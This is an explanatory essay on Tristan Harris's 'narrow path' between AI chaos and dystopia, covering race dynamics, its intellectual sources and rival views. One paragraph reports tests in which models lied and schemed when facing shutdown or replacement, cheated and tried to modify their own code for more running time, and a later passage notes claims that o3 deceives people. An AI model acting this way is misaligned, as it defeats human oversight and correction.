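# Tristan Harris's "narrow path" between AI chaos and AI dystopia

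## What Harris argues

The "narrow path" is Tristan Harris's name for a way of bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into society that matches power with responsibility at every level. Harris thinks two other outcomes are more likely: chaos, if AI's power spreads to everyone without safeguards, and dystopia, if a few companies or governments keep it for themselves. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) presents the argument, which he first made in a TED talk in Vancouver on 9 April 2025.

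Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that campaigns for technology built around people's well-being. CHT worked mainly on social media until 2023. Then, as he told the podcast The Great Simplification, people inside AI companies called him and his co-founder Aza Raskin to say that competition between the companies had got out of control. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a policy plan with almost the same title, is a separate work by the campaign group ControlAI.

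### The possible and the probable

Harris separates what a technology could do (the "possible") from what it will probably do, given the incentives of the people who build and sell it. His example is social media, which could give everyone a voice. But the companies made their money by holding users' attention, and he says it was obvious in 2017 that this business model would reward compulsive scrolling, distraction and political division. He regards the harm as preventable because the companies could have chosen a different business model.

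Harris thinks AI's potential is larger because a general improvement in intelligence speeds up every field at once, whereas progress in biotechnology does nothing for rocketry. He borrows the image of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and puts its population at a million. For comparison, he notes that the Manhattan Project had about 50 scientists of Nobel calibre working for about five years.

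Harris based his forecast of what was probable for social media on its business model. For AI, he first asks who will end up holding all this power, and returns to incentives only later. He puts no numbers on "probable" in either case.

### Let it rip, lock it down

Harris pictures two axes. Along one, AI's power spreads out to individuals, businesses, scientists and developing countries. He calls this "let it rip", which means open-sourcing AI (publishing models so that anyone can download, run and alter them), deregulating it and deploying it quickly throughout society. He grants that this has real benefits, such as giving a 16-year-old access to the latest models or a developing country a model trained on its own language and culture. But because nothing binds this power to responsibility, he expects deepfakes and other machine-made content to overwhelm public information, fraud to rise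 sharply, hackers to threaten critical infrastructure and malicious people to do dangerous new things with biology.

The natural response is to "lock it down", which is Harris's other axis. Governments would regulate heavily and let only a few trusted players handle the strongest systems, much as they do with defence firms and dangerous biology labs. But those few players would then hold more wealth and power than anyone has before. Harris imagines authoritarian states using AI to watch and control whole populations, and asks his audience whom they would trust with "a million times more power" than anyone else. The figure is rhetorical, but the question doesn't depend on it and applies equally to a company, a state or a well-meaning chief executive.

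In his talk *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris (2025) called chaos an "endgame attractor", a borrowed term for a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. This is a stronger claim than that both directions carry risks, because it implies that a society which merely drifts will end up in one bad state or the other, which would make the path narrow. The lists of harms don't really establish this claim, because they give reasons to fear the far end of each axis but little evidence on whether a moderate amount of openness or central control leads to the extreme.

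The narrow path is Harris's answer to both chaos and dystopia. He defines it by responsibility rather than by a position on either axis, so it could in principle include both quite open and quite tightly controlled systems, provided that whoever has power is held responsible for how they use it.

Harris admits that all this assumes people can control AI, which he doubts. He points to tests in which leading models lied and schemed when told they would be shut down or replaced, cheated when they were about to lose a game, and tried to modify their own code to get more running time. If that is right, the country of geniuses is full of deceptive and unstable ones, and the question of who should hold the power may have no good answer, because nobody would hold it. Loss of control is a third way to fail that lies on neither axis, and some critics think it should have come first.

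### The race, and the way out of it

Harris argues that competition pushes developers to release AI quickly. He says they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, and see lawsuits, lost jobs and safety risks as trivial compared with the prize for getting there first. In his view, a developer with better intentions faces the same pressure. In an interview on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) on 2 April 2026, he used Anthropic as the example. If it releases weaker models, or releases them later, he said, it loses users, investors and influence over policy, and its commitment to safety no longer affects the race.

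Harris says people put up with this because they believe it is inevitable, and he wants them to call it difficult instead. In his argument, believing it is inevitable helps bring it about, because a developer who is sure that someone else will build dangerous AI has no reason to refrain.

Harris explains the next step most fully in the spoken talk. He argues that the people building AI currently know that the public is confused about it. Each assumes that the others will go ahead and knows that the others assume the same, so racing is the rational choice. If a shared and public conviction that the current path is unacceptable replaced this confusion, the rational choice would be to look for another path together. He is asking for common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it.

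A toy example shows how this could work, using invented numbers that are not Harris's. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A expects B to race. A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. B reasons the same way, and they both get 1 when they could have had 4. If A is instead confident that B will hold back, it gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it holds back. A's preferences are the same in both cases, and only its expectation about B has changed. If $p$ is the probability A gives to B holding back, A does better by holding back when $4p > 3p + (1-p)$, or $p > 1/2$.

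This is also why private doubts aren't enough. A might dislike the race and correctly believe that B dislikes it too. But if A suspects that B thinks A is eager to race, A should expect B to race in self-defence, and so A races as well. The worry goes away only when each knows that the other knows about its dislike of the race.

This result supports Harris, but it depends on the value of racing alone. If that value is 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes the market or a military lead, racing is better whatever B does (5 against 4 if B holds back, 1 against 0 if B races). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers can understand each other perfectly and still race. Common knowledge doesn't provide inspectors or penalties, and each developer will hold back only if the expected penalty for cheating is more than 1. If inspectors would catch a cheat half the time, the penalty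 itself has to be more than 2.

Harris's account of the incentives sounds more like the second game than the first. He says that nothing compares with the prize of reaching AGI first, and in March 2026, on The Great Simplification, he described the race as following the logic of a prisoner's dilemma. The second game could turn back into the first if his claim about control is right, because a developer that can't control what it builds doesn't really collect the winner's prize, so the payoff of 5 shrinks.

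He explained this on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, whose transcript The Singju Post published on 27 November 2025 as *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* He said that people accept that current AI is uncontrollable, then object that China will build it if America stops. That objection, he argued, assumes without saying so that China's AI would be controllable. He concluded that the leading powers need to agree to pause, slow down or set red lines until someone can build AI that people can control. This makes the argument more demanding than the slogan about clarity suggests. Beyond a general sense that AI is dangerous, rivals have to share the specific belief that winning is worth little, and each has to be confident that the other holds it.

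Verification is still a problem even then, since a developer can promise restraint and keep training in private. Harris cites the nuclear test ban, restraint in editing the human germ line and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as precedents for coordination. He mentions that the test ban came with a system for mutual monitoring and enforcement, but doesn't describe an equivalent for AI. He grants that AI is a much harder case than any of these.

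### From four measures to seven principles

Harris ends the talk with a few steps he calls simple and uncontroversial. To prevent chaos, he proposes restricting manipulative AI companions for children and adopting product liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms their products cause. To prevent dystopia, he proposes stronger whistleblower protections and worldwide advocacy against pervasive surveillance. He says some whistleblowers have given up millions of dollars in stock options to speak.

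These measures are modest next to the dangers he has just described, and none of them stops a race directly, but two could still affect it. Liability makes shortcuts more expensive, and whistleblowers tell outsiders what the developers already know, which is necessary for the common knowledge he wants.

A year later CHT filled in the programme with a report, whose summary page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap*, repeats the phrase about matching power with responsibility. In shortened form, its seven principles are:

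1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently, under independent oversight.
2. They owe the public a duty of care and should face consequences when their products cause foreseeable harm.
3. AI design should put human well-being first, with special protection for children and teenagers.
4. AI should extend what people can do and should not automate away meaningful work.
5. Innovation should not cost people their rights, including control over their data and likeness.
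6. Countries should agree on limits to AI.
7. Society should balance the power that AI brings, with a real say for the public.

The first two principles put the idea of responsibility into practice. The Center for Humane Technology's page for *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Harris appears, states the rule behind them, that the burden of proof belongs to the builder. The fifth and seventh address the fear of dystopia, and the sixth addresses the race. The principle about work is new compared with the talk, which mentioned technological unemployment only in passing.

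For each principle, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) proposes changes to norms, laws and product design. Its staff explained how these fit together in the podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* (2 April 2026). Changed norms create public demand for laws, laws push companies towards safer designs by making them accountable, and safer products change what the public expects.

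Liability is the clearest case. The norm is that AI is a product, and that its maker and its users are both responsible for harm. The AI LEAD Act, a bill sponsored by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would make this norm law. The design change would be safety features for AI, comparable to seat belts and airbags in cars. Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at CHT, likes the approach partly because it needs little detailed regulation. Companies that have to pay for harm can work out for themselves how to prevent it.

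The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) takes the same approach to chatbots that imitate people. It has worked on lawsuits over the suicides of two teenage boys who had formed close relationships with chatbots. It proposes a norm that people should not humanise AI. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, objects to designing chatbots that use human speech patterns, have invented backstories and always validate the user's beliefs. CHT also opposes legal personhood for AI. In one of the lawsuits, Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, which CHT staff see as a first step towards personhood. A family might then have to sue the chatbot, which can't pay damages, instead of the company.

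On safety, they want testing standards that companies must meet before release, outside audits, and whistleblower protection like that in a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley. On work, they suggest taxes that favour spending on employees over replacing them, apprenticeships, and contributions from AI companies to help displaced workers.

Eight days after the episode came out, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris himself called the roadmap's measures "much smaller relative to the problems" he had been discussing.

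### How the framing has shifted

In 2025 Harris warned of two opposite outcomes, but in 2026 he talks mostly about one, an "anti-human future" in which ordinary people lose their jobs and then their political influence. The title of *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (Harris, 2026), an episode of the podcast *Making Sense* dated 10 April 2026, reflects this change. He had already moved in this direction by 10 February, when Fortune (2026) reported his warning that human political power could become diluted as AI takes over jobs.

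Harris draws on "The Intelligence Curse", an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that compares AI to oil. A government that gets most of its income from oil has little reason to invest in its people, because it doesn't need their work or their taxes. Harris argues that if most growth came from AI, governments and companies would have just as little reason to invest in people, who would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. He would like an "intelligence dividend" instead, and mentions Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a model.

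Harris's 2026 version changes his original picture more than he acknowledges. In the TED talk, concentrated power resulted from locking AI down in response to chaos. In the 2026 version, it results from an almost unregulated race, without any lockdown. CHT also says in its roadmap that power keeps concentrating even as open-sourcing spreads the technology. So chaos and dystopia could arrive together, and choosing one would not protect a society from the other. That arguably strengthens the case for responsibility, but it makes the two axes a less accurate way to describe the danger.

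The old pairing of chaos and dystopia still appears. In its description of a CHT podcast episode with the economist Sam Hammond, *The Narrow Path*, by Harris, Barcay and Raskin, presents centralised dystopia and uncontrollable chaos as the alternatives to a narrow path. Raskin's 2026 interview on the business podcast Masters of Scale, *The race no one can win*, covered the choice between "open chaos and concentrated power". In March 2026, Harris opened his interview on The Great Simplification with a mock report from a world that had solved its problems, and included limits on decentralising AI among the solutions. He also said in the interview that people can commit to finding a path before they can see all of it.

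His international proposals have become more specific. In the April conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, he wanted a "red line phone" between Washington and Beijing so that both leaders would know when AI escaped control. He also wanted a ban, with prison sentences, on closed-loop self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly runs its own experiments and rewrites itself without human involvement. Domestically, he suggested naming laws after the films whose plots they should prevent. A "No Big Brother" law would stop mass surveillance, and a "No HAL 9000" law would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless someone could verify that it was controllable.

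He also spoke more frankly about defection, saying that the United States and China have a history of claiming to cooperate in good faith while secretly defecting on each other. But he argued that rivals have still cooperated on survival, as India and Pakistan did over the Indus waters, and that AI belongs in the same category. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't explain how either side would catch the other cheating.

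By autumn, Harris was speaking to audiences well beyond the technology world. In Fox News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness* (2026), posted on 19 September, he discussed safety tests that went wrong and growing calls for the industry to hold back. On 8 October, Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) quoted his shortest statement of the coordination argument so far, that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows "the fear of me losing to you".

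In the table, this means the payoff when both race falls below the payoff for holding back while the other races. A would then hold back even if it expected B to race, so it would not need to trust B. But A's restraint may not save A. If B's system would destroy everyone anyway, A loses as much by holding back as by racing, and a minor consideration could decide its choice. Harris suggested one in both the November 2025 and April 2026 interviews, when he said that some developers, convinced that the end is coming regardless, might prefer to be the one who built the machine that causes it. He thinks fear alone worked better with nuclear weapons because nuclear war offers no such consolation.

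## Where the framing comes from

Harris took the two bad outcomes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilisation as a whole. The word "narrow" probably comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), a book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on the origins of liberty. The book reached CHT through the economist Samuel Hammond.

### Two attractors and a bowling lane

Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which develops social theory about how open societies can govern themselves. In June 2021 he was a guest on *Your Undivided Attention*, the podcast that Harris co-hosts for CHT. According to the episode's web page, Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), he was already a friend and mentor of Harris. He argued that the world's crises belong to one "meta-crisis" with three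 underlying causes: rivalry drives arms races and the overuse of shared resources, societies wear away what they depend on, from ecosystems to people's attention, and technology speeds up its own improvement.

He thinks any civilisation that leaves these causes alone will destroy itself. After 1945 the superpowers contained the danger through the United Nations, the Bretton Woods agreements on the world economy and mutually assured destruction. But that order wasn't built for a world with many nuclear states, non-state groups that have catastrophic weapons, and an economy pressing against the planet's limits. Without a replacement, he said, societies are moving towards one of two attractors, oppression or chaos. He wanted a "third attractor" that could manage global risk without becoming either, and he thought it had to be the people themselves, thoroughly educated and helped by humane technology.

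In 2021, Schmachtenberger's example of oppression was China's digital authoritarianism, and his example of chaos was the failure of Western governments to restrain the market. So he would have classed a company too powerful for anyone to check as a symptom of chaos, whereas Harris's TED talk treats it as a symptom of dystopia and uses hackers, fraudsters and amateur biologists as its examples of chaos.

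Schmachtenberger developed the idea in two long interviews with the media channel Rebel Wisdom in August 2022. The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022) summarises the two likely outcomes as chaotic breakdown and the authoritarian control that people build in response to it. (Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019 had already linked dangerous technology to pressure for surveillance.) A blog post, *Daniel Schmachtenberger and the third attractor* (2022), quotes him on why a good alternative is hard to find. He says groups can coordinate informally up to roughly the number of people one person can know well. Early empires outgrew that limit and turned to command hierarchies, which he blames for many of today's problems. Civilization Emerging's *In Search of the Third Attractor* lists a chapter of the second interview as "Benevolent dictatorship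 doesn't work", which suggests he doesn't think a wiser ruler would help.

The framing relies heavily on the word "attractor," which describes a social order only if something pulls it back after a disturbance. If breakdown reliably provokes authoritarian control, then chaos is a stage on the way to oppression, and a system wouldn't settle in it. It's also unclear why an educated public would be an attractor, since well-educated people can still end up in an arms race.

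The Center for Humane Technology illustrated the idea with a bowling lane in an undated essay about the meta-crisis, written after Harris and Schmachtenberger appeared together on Joe Rogan's podcast. The essay uses GPT-3 as its example of powerful AI, which suggests that it predates ChatGPT. Society is compared to a bowler trying to send a ball down the middle of the lane. One gutter is "Centralized Dystopia", in which governments or other powerful groups use technology to control society. The other is "Decentralized Chaos and Catastrophe", in which anyone can use technology as a weapon. In this comparison, both gutters are widening, so the lane between them is getting narrower.

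Nearly all of the TED argument is already in this essay, including the idea that dystopia can begin as a response to chaos. The standard for avoiding both outcomes has changed, though. The essay asks for a balance between power and wisdom, which might mean slowing a technology down, for instance by banning facial recognition, or raising people's awareness of what it does. Harris still likes this version, and in the *Modern Wisdom* interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he quoted Schmachtenberger's warning that nobody can have the power of gods without their "wisdom, love, and prudence". But the TED talk asks for responsibility, which is easier to legislate than wisdom because courts can hold companies liable.

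### Hammond and the X-ray glasses

Aza Raskin described the other influence in June 2025, when Hammond was the guest on Harris's podcast. Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and calls himself a techno-realist. Raskin said that the TED talk had borrowed a little from a speech he had heard Hammond give at a small conference in Berkeley the year before. Hammond had in turn borrowed from "The AI Dilemma", the presentation that Harris and Raskin gave in 2023. Raskin didn't specify what Harris took, but it was most likely the name, since CHT already had the pair of bad outcomes. Hammond said in the same conversation that the concept came from *The Narrow Corridor*.

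Hammond's speech opened with a thought experiment. One morning everyone wakes up with glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society could respond in three ways:

- People could change their norms, give up on privacy and get used to nudity.
- They could protect themselves, by putting copper in their walls and lead in their underwear.
- The government could confiscate the glasses and keep the only pairs for itself.

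He expected some mixture of all three. The one thing that wouldn't happen is no change.

Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host, applied this to CHT's framing. If everyone has the glasses there is chaos, if only the government has them there is dystopia, and if people simply adapt they abandon the norms their society was built on. He wanted a narrow path that avoids all three. Oddly, he left out self-protection, the copper and the lead, though it is the most attractive of Hammond's responses and needs neither universal restraint nor a trusted government. Raskin later returned to a similar idea when he called for an "Apollo mission" to strengthen society's defences.

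Harris's examples of chaos mostly involve people doing harm on purpose, but Hammond also worries that legal uses of AI could overwhelm institutions through sheer volume. If everyone had an AI lawyer, people could sue each other constantly, and courts that still employ human stenographers would fall behind. Private services might then displace the courts, much as Uber displaced taxi commissions. Hammond wants government to adopt AI faster, and he would combine stricter safety rules for the leading AI developers with a mass repeal of older regulations in sectors like health and finance.

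Hammond and CHT disagree more sharply elsewhere. Hammond thinks some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable, and that the useful argument is about its limits and who governs it. Harris regards talk of inevitability as self-fulfilling, although Raskin said in the episode that AI makes total surveillance inevitable. Hammond's top priority is for the United States and its allies to keep their lead in chips, models and energy, and then to export AI with built-in protections for privacy and civil liberties. He argues that the Arab Spring brought down states that weren't ready for social media, and that China learned from it to control its information networks. He thinks China is now well adapted to a world full of open AI models. Raskin raised Harris's objection that the winner of the AI race might not control what it builds.

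Hammond questioned that premise too. He said the largest language models had become far easier to align with what their users and developers intend than those of two or three years earlier. Raskin replied that OpenAI's o3 deceived people more than its predecessors had. Hammond didn't think the problem was insurmountable, and he was more concerned about AI that obeys the wrong person, such as a man who sets an AI agent to terrorise his ex-girlfriend. No amount of alignment prevents that kind of misuse, so on Hammond's view, who holds the power matters even when control works perfectly. But if Raskin is right, Hammond's plan to stay ahead speeds up the arrival of AI that nobody can steer.

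### The narrow corridor

In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson try to explain why so few societies have been free for long. Their argument can be drawn as a graph with society's power along the bottom and the state's power up the side. Where society is strong and the state weak, the state is an "absent Leviathan" (Thomas Hobbes's name for the state) that can't keep order or provide basic services. Where the state is strong and society weak, it is a "despotic Leviathan". Liberty survives in the corridor between them, where each side is strong enough to push the other. Citizens demand more from the state and resist its abuses, the state grows more capable, and citizens organise better to keep up with it.

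The two men also built a formal model of this race. They first circulated it as a working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, and the later version is Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*. An elite controls the state, whose capacity is $s$. Society's capacity, meaning its ability to organise and act together, is $x$. Both lie between 0 and 1, and both wear away unless their owners invest. The two sides then fight over the economy's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if

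$$s \ge x + \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is luck, a random number that favours neither side and is most likely to be close to zero.

If $H$ is the cumulative distribution of $\sigma$, the elite wins with probability $H(s-x)$. Extra capacity raises either side's chance of winning at the rate $h(s-x)$, where $h$ is the slope of $H$. This rate is highest when the two sides are level, because then a small advantage can decide the contest. When one side is far ahead, extra effort hardly changes the odds for either of them. In the model, capacity is also harder to build below a certain threshold, as when a state with no tax offices tries to open its first.

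Three outcomes are stable. In an inclusive state, the capacities of state and society both rise to their maximum, $x = s = 1$. In a despotic state, society's capacity falls to zero, and in a weak state, the state's capacity does. In both cases, the other side's capacity ends up below its maximum. The despotic state is less capable than the inclusive one because an elite without a rival has little reason to keep investing.

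The model also implies that the same shock can have opposite effects on different societies. The following numbers are invented, but they keep the shape of the model. Suppose a little more capacity is worth $1 - |s-x|$, and the marginal cost of keeping capacity from shrinking is 0.7 for both sides. Then both build up when

$$1 - |s-x| > 0.7, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad |s-x| < 0.3$$

If the gap between the state's capacity and society's is larger than 0.3, both decline, and once the weaker side drops below 0.2, the added difficulty of rebuilding makes it collapse. The corridor is where the gap is under 0.3. Now a war forces three states to add 0.2 to their capacity, while society's capacity is 0.5 in each country.

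| Country | State before | Gap before | State after | Gap after | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Both reach 1 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Society 0, state 0.3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Both reach 1 |

The war leaves A inside the corridor, pushes B out and brings C in. B's state seems to benefit at first, but it ends up with less than half its prewar capacity. Cheap AI surveillance could work like the war, with an effect that depends on how strong a country's citizens are when it arrives.

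Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, which all faced repeated threats of war. The Swiss cantons already had assemblies and a tradition of sworn pacts, and the Habsburg threat pushed them to build common institutions that stayed answerable to the cantons. In Prussia, Frederick William wanted money for an army. In 1653 he was granted six years of taxes, to be collected by his own officials, and within a few years he was taxing without the consent of the representative Estates and arresting their leaders. In Montenegro, the clans fought the Ottomans but wouldn't accept a central state. They revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman later assassinated him.

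These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The claim that the inclusive state became the most capable rests on taxes of about 10% of national income in Switzerland around 1860, compared with 5% in Prussia. The Prussian figure comes from a historical estimate. For Switzerland, recorded central taxes were only 1.8%, and Acemoglu and Robinson had no historical totals for the cantons, so they extrapolated back from the much larger share that local taxes had in 1965 and 2018.

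In the model, the despotic and weak outcomes are stable when the players are short-sighted. If both sides care enough about the future, only the inclusive outcome is stable, and a society reaches it from any starting point. This gives some theoretical support to Harris's appeals for foresight, although the model describes elites and citizens and does not include competing AI companies.

### The corridor and AGI

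Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They argue that AGI could push societies out of it on either side. A state could use AGI to watch everyone, or private groups could adopt it faster than the state does, until billions of AI agents acting for their users make society too complicated for officials to understand or govern.

AGI could make officials' individual decisions cheaper and fairer. America's tax agency audits many low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for old software to check. A more capable system could audit the complicated returns of the rich. But cheap monitoring also makes it possible to punish every minor offence, and legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would overlook some offences. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall self-driving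 software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as it had learned to do from human drivers. The authors think enforcement that strict would seem draconian if applied to people.

A whole agency could become one AI system that runs copies of itself to handle its cases. This might remove delays and inconsistency, but it would also leave decisions to very few people unless the designers deliberately gave others a share of control. Bullock and colleagues regard that concentration of control as incompatible with a free society.

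The third level is democracy. A "digital twin", an AI model of one citizen's preferences, could vote or comment on laws when that citizen has no time to. Governments would hear from far more people. But someone could manipulate the twins, the twins could misjudge what people want, and citizens might lose something valuable by no longer taking part themselves.

The paper maps possible outcomes without estimating which way AGI is more likely to push society. However, it cites the history of factory employment, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and so strengthened society against the elite. By the same reasoning, AI that replaces workers would weaken society, which is close to what Harris has warned about since 2026. It recommends privacy technology, human oversight of AI officials, local experiments and more forecasting. These are sensible, but so general that a government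 could adopt all of them without knowing whether it was still in the corridor.

### A path, an attractor and a corridor

Raskin used "narrow path" and "narrow corridor" interchangeably in his conversation with Hammond, but they imply different things about how much work it takes to stay safe. The formal corridor and, by definition, Schmachtenberger's third attractor are like a bowl, where a marble rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. Acemoglu (2015) was already using the same mathematical vocabulary in *Political Economy of State Building*, when he lectured on "basins of attraction", the sets of starting points that lead to each outcome. Harris's path is more like a ridge, where a walker has to watch every step, because the TED talk describes nothing that would pull a society back once it started to slip.

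Bullock and colleagues take a middle position. They call the corridor "meta-stable", meaning it survives small shocks but not every large one, and they think institutions have to keep adapting as technology changes the balance. In the invented example, country B was stable until the war, which was a large enough shock to push it out of the corridor.

If the path is a ridge, regulators can never relax, and one careless government can undo its predecessors' work. A bowl is hard to get into, but once people are in it, their own incentives do much to keep them there. The closest thing to a bowl in Harris's programme is CHT's hope that norms, laws and safer products will reinforce one another. The proposal would be stronger if CHT explained how they would keep doing so when companies resist.

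The two pictures also treat companies differently. Harris groups "states and CEOs" together as holders of centralised power. In the corridor picture, the opposing forces are the state and society, and an AI company that takes over the work of courts and regulators looks more like a private force that weakens the state. Strengthening the regulator then moves the country back towards the corridor. In Harris's picture, it looks like a step towards lockdown, even if the regulator is the only body able to restrain the company. Neither picture works well for a company that has merged with the government meant to oversee it.

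The bowling lane adds a limitation because it is effectively a single line. Moving away from one gutter means moving towards the other, so the safest place is the middle. With two axes, the power of the state and the power of society can grow together, and in the formal model the best outcome is the corner where both are at their maximum. Harris also draws two axes, but he discusses the far end of each separately and doesn't describe that corner. The better world he imagined on The Great Simplification had limits on decentralised AI. The corridor suggests the option of letting citizens become more powerful while making sure that public institutions keep up.

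Still, the corridor's two parties, the state and its citizens, are both human. Bullock and colleagues discuss loss of control as a hazard for governments that use AGI, but their graph has no axis for an AI system that pursues its own ends. A state and its citizens could both lose control of such a system even if the power between them were perfectly balanced.

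## Views that compete with the framing

Most of the writers who disagree with Harris's framing were responding to AI companies, proposed laws or each other, not to him. The exceptions are Hammond, who argued with CHT on its podcast, and The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), which has Harris as a main target but came out two years before the TED talk. The other writers' arguments are still relevant to his framing, and some can be answered with what he has said elsewhere.

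### Many defenders

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, suspects that giving everyone powerful models is safer than restricting them. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed government standards for the most capable models. He argues that these models are general-purpose, like computers, so nobody can guarantee that a user won't do harm with one. A regulator who wants that guarantee has to limit the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the full model, which can do more than the service. If AI becomes very powerful, anyone who wants money or influence will need full access too. The restriction then favours the rich and the ruthless, who can steal the model, spend the $100 million or so that Howard thought it cost to train one, or work their way into an organisation that has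 it.

Howard would rather regulate what people do with AI than who may build it. He wants companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he wants governments to secure that infrastructure. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would take a lot of work, but less than policing every computer. He also expects most people to use AI to create and protect, so attackers would face far more defenders than a few companies could employ.

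Harris shares Howard's fear of concentrated power. They disagree about whether having more defenders is enough, and the answer probably depends on the attack. One person who finds a software flaw can write a patch for everyone. A pathogen is harder to defend against, because each potential victim needs protection and the attacker has to succeed only once. Howard also assumes that a model can't do harm until somebody uses it, which is less convincing once developers let models act on their own during testing.

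Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, accepts that some technologies favour attackers and wants to speed up the ones that favour defenders. He called this "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Better air filtration, for example, protects people from an airborne disease whoever released it, and no authority has to watch anyone.

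The difficulty with defensive acceleration is funding. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that safety and security are often public goods that the market undersupplies. A defensive acceleration programme advertised with Buterin's 80,000 Hours interview supports founders for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. The programme could produce defences that customers will buy, but not necessarily ones that protect people who pay nothing. Harris could reasonably say that defence also needs public money and rules.

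Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, discussed liability and then a stronger fallback, a global "soft pause". Bitcoinist reported that the chips in the most powerful machines would need weekly signatures from several international bodies. Withholding those signatures could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Although Buterin advocates decentralisation, this fallback relies on a lot of central control, which puts him closer to Harris than to Howard.

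More recent opponents of centralised AI concede that the trend is against them. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, accepts that more intelligence takes more computing power and ever larger data centres, and that concentrated power could be the default. But the author thinks voters and legislators can still choose otherwise, and warns that governments have taken away too much freedom even when the threat was real, as in the McCarthy era, when there were Soviet spies in America.

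Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, trace the problem to the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people. That goal rewards giving very few people control of huge resources. They estimate that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI gave OpenAI's roughly 150 staff about as much capital per head as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975. They think a debate about who should get the finished model starts too late. They would rather fund technology that helps people work together, which is consistent with Harris's recent warnings about AI replacing workers.

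### Watching everyone, or watching the chips

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If it had taken only glass, metal and a battery, no government could have kept the secret for long or collected all the materials.

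His hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

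- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone wants to forbid.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive few. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. He therefore doesn't think deterrence or ordinary policing would be enough. For the same reason, Howard's large majority of well-meaning people wouldn't be enough either.

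He therefore argues that a general defence would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Policing can stop individuals, but it does little about states that would each gain by striking first, and it could make those states more dangerous. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

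Bostrom doesn't recommend building a global surveillance system. He treats his "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he leaves the weighing of costs and benefits to others. But he warns against waiting until someone discovers a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, because the system would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. Keeping such a system on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would also be dangerous. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate, as one safeguard.

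This is the dystopia Harris fears. The tag is meant to detect acts that over 99% of people condemn, but it records everything else too, and a later government could use it against dissidents. Harris also has a reply specific to AI. Training the strongest models takes a huge number of specialised chips, so a government could monitor the chips instead of people.

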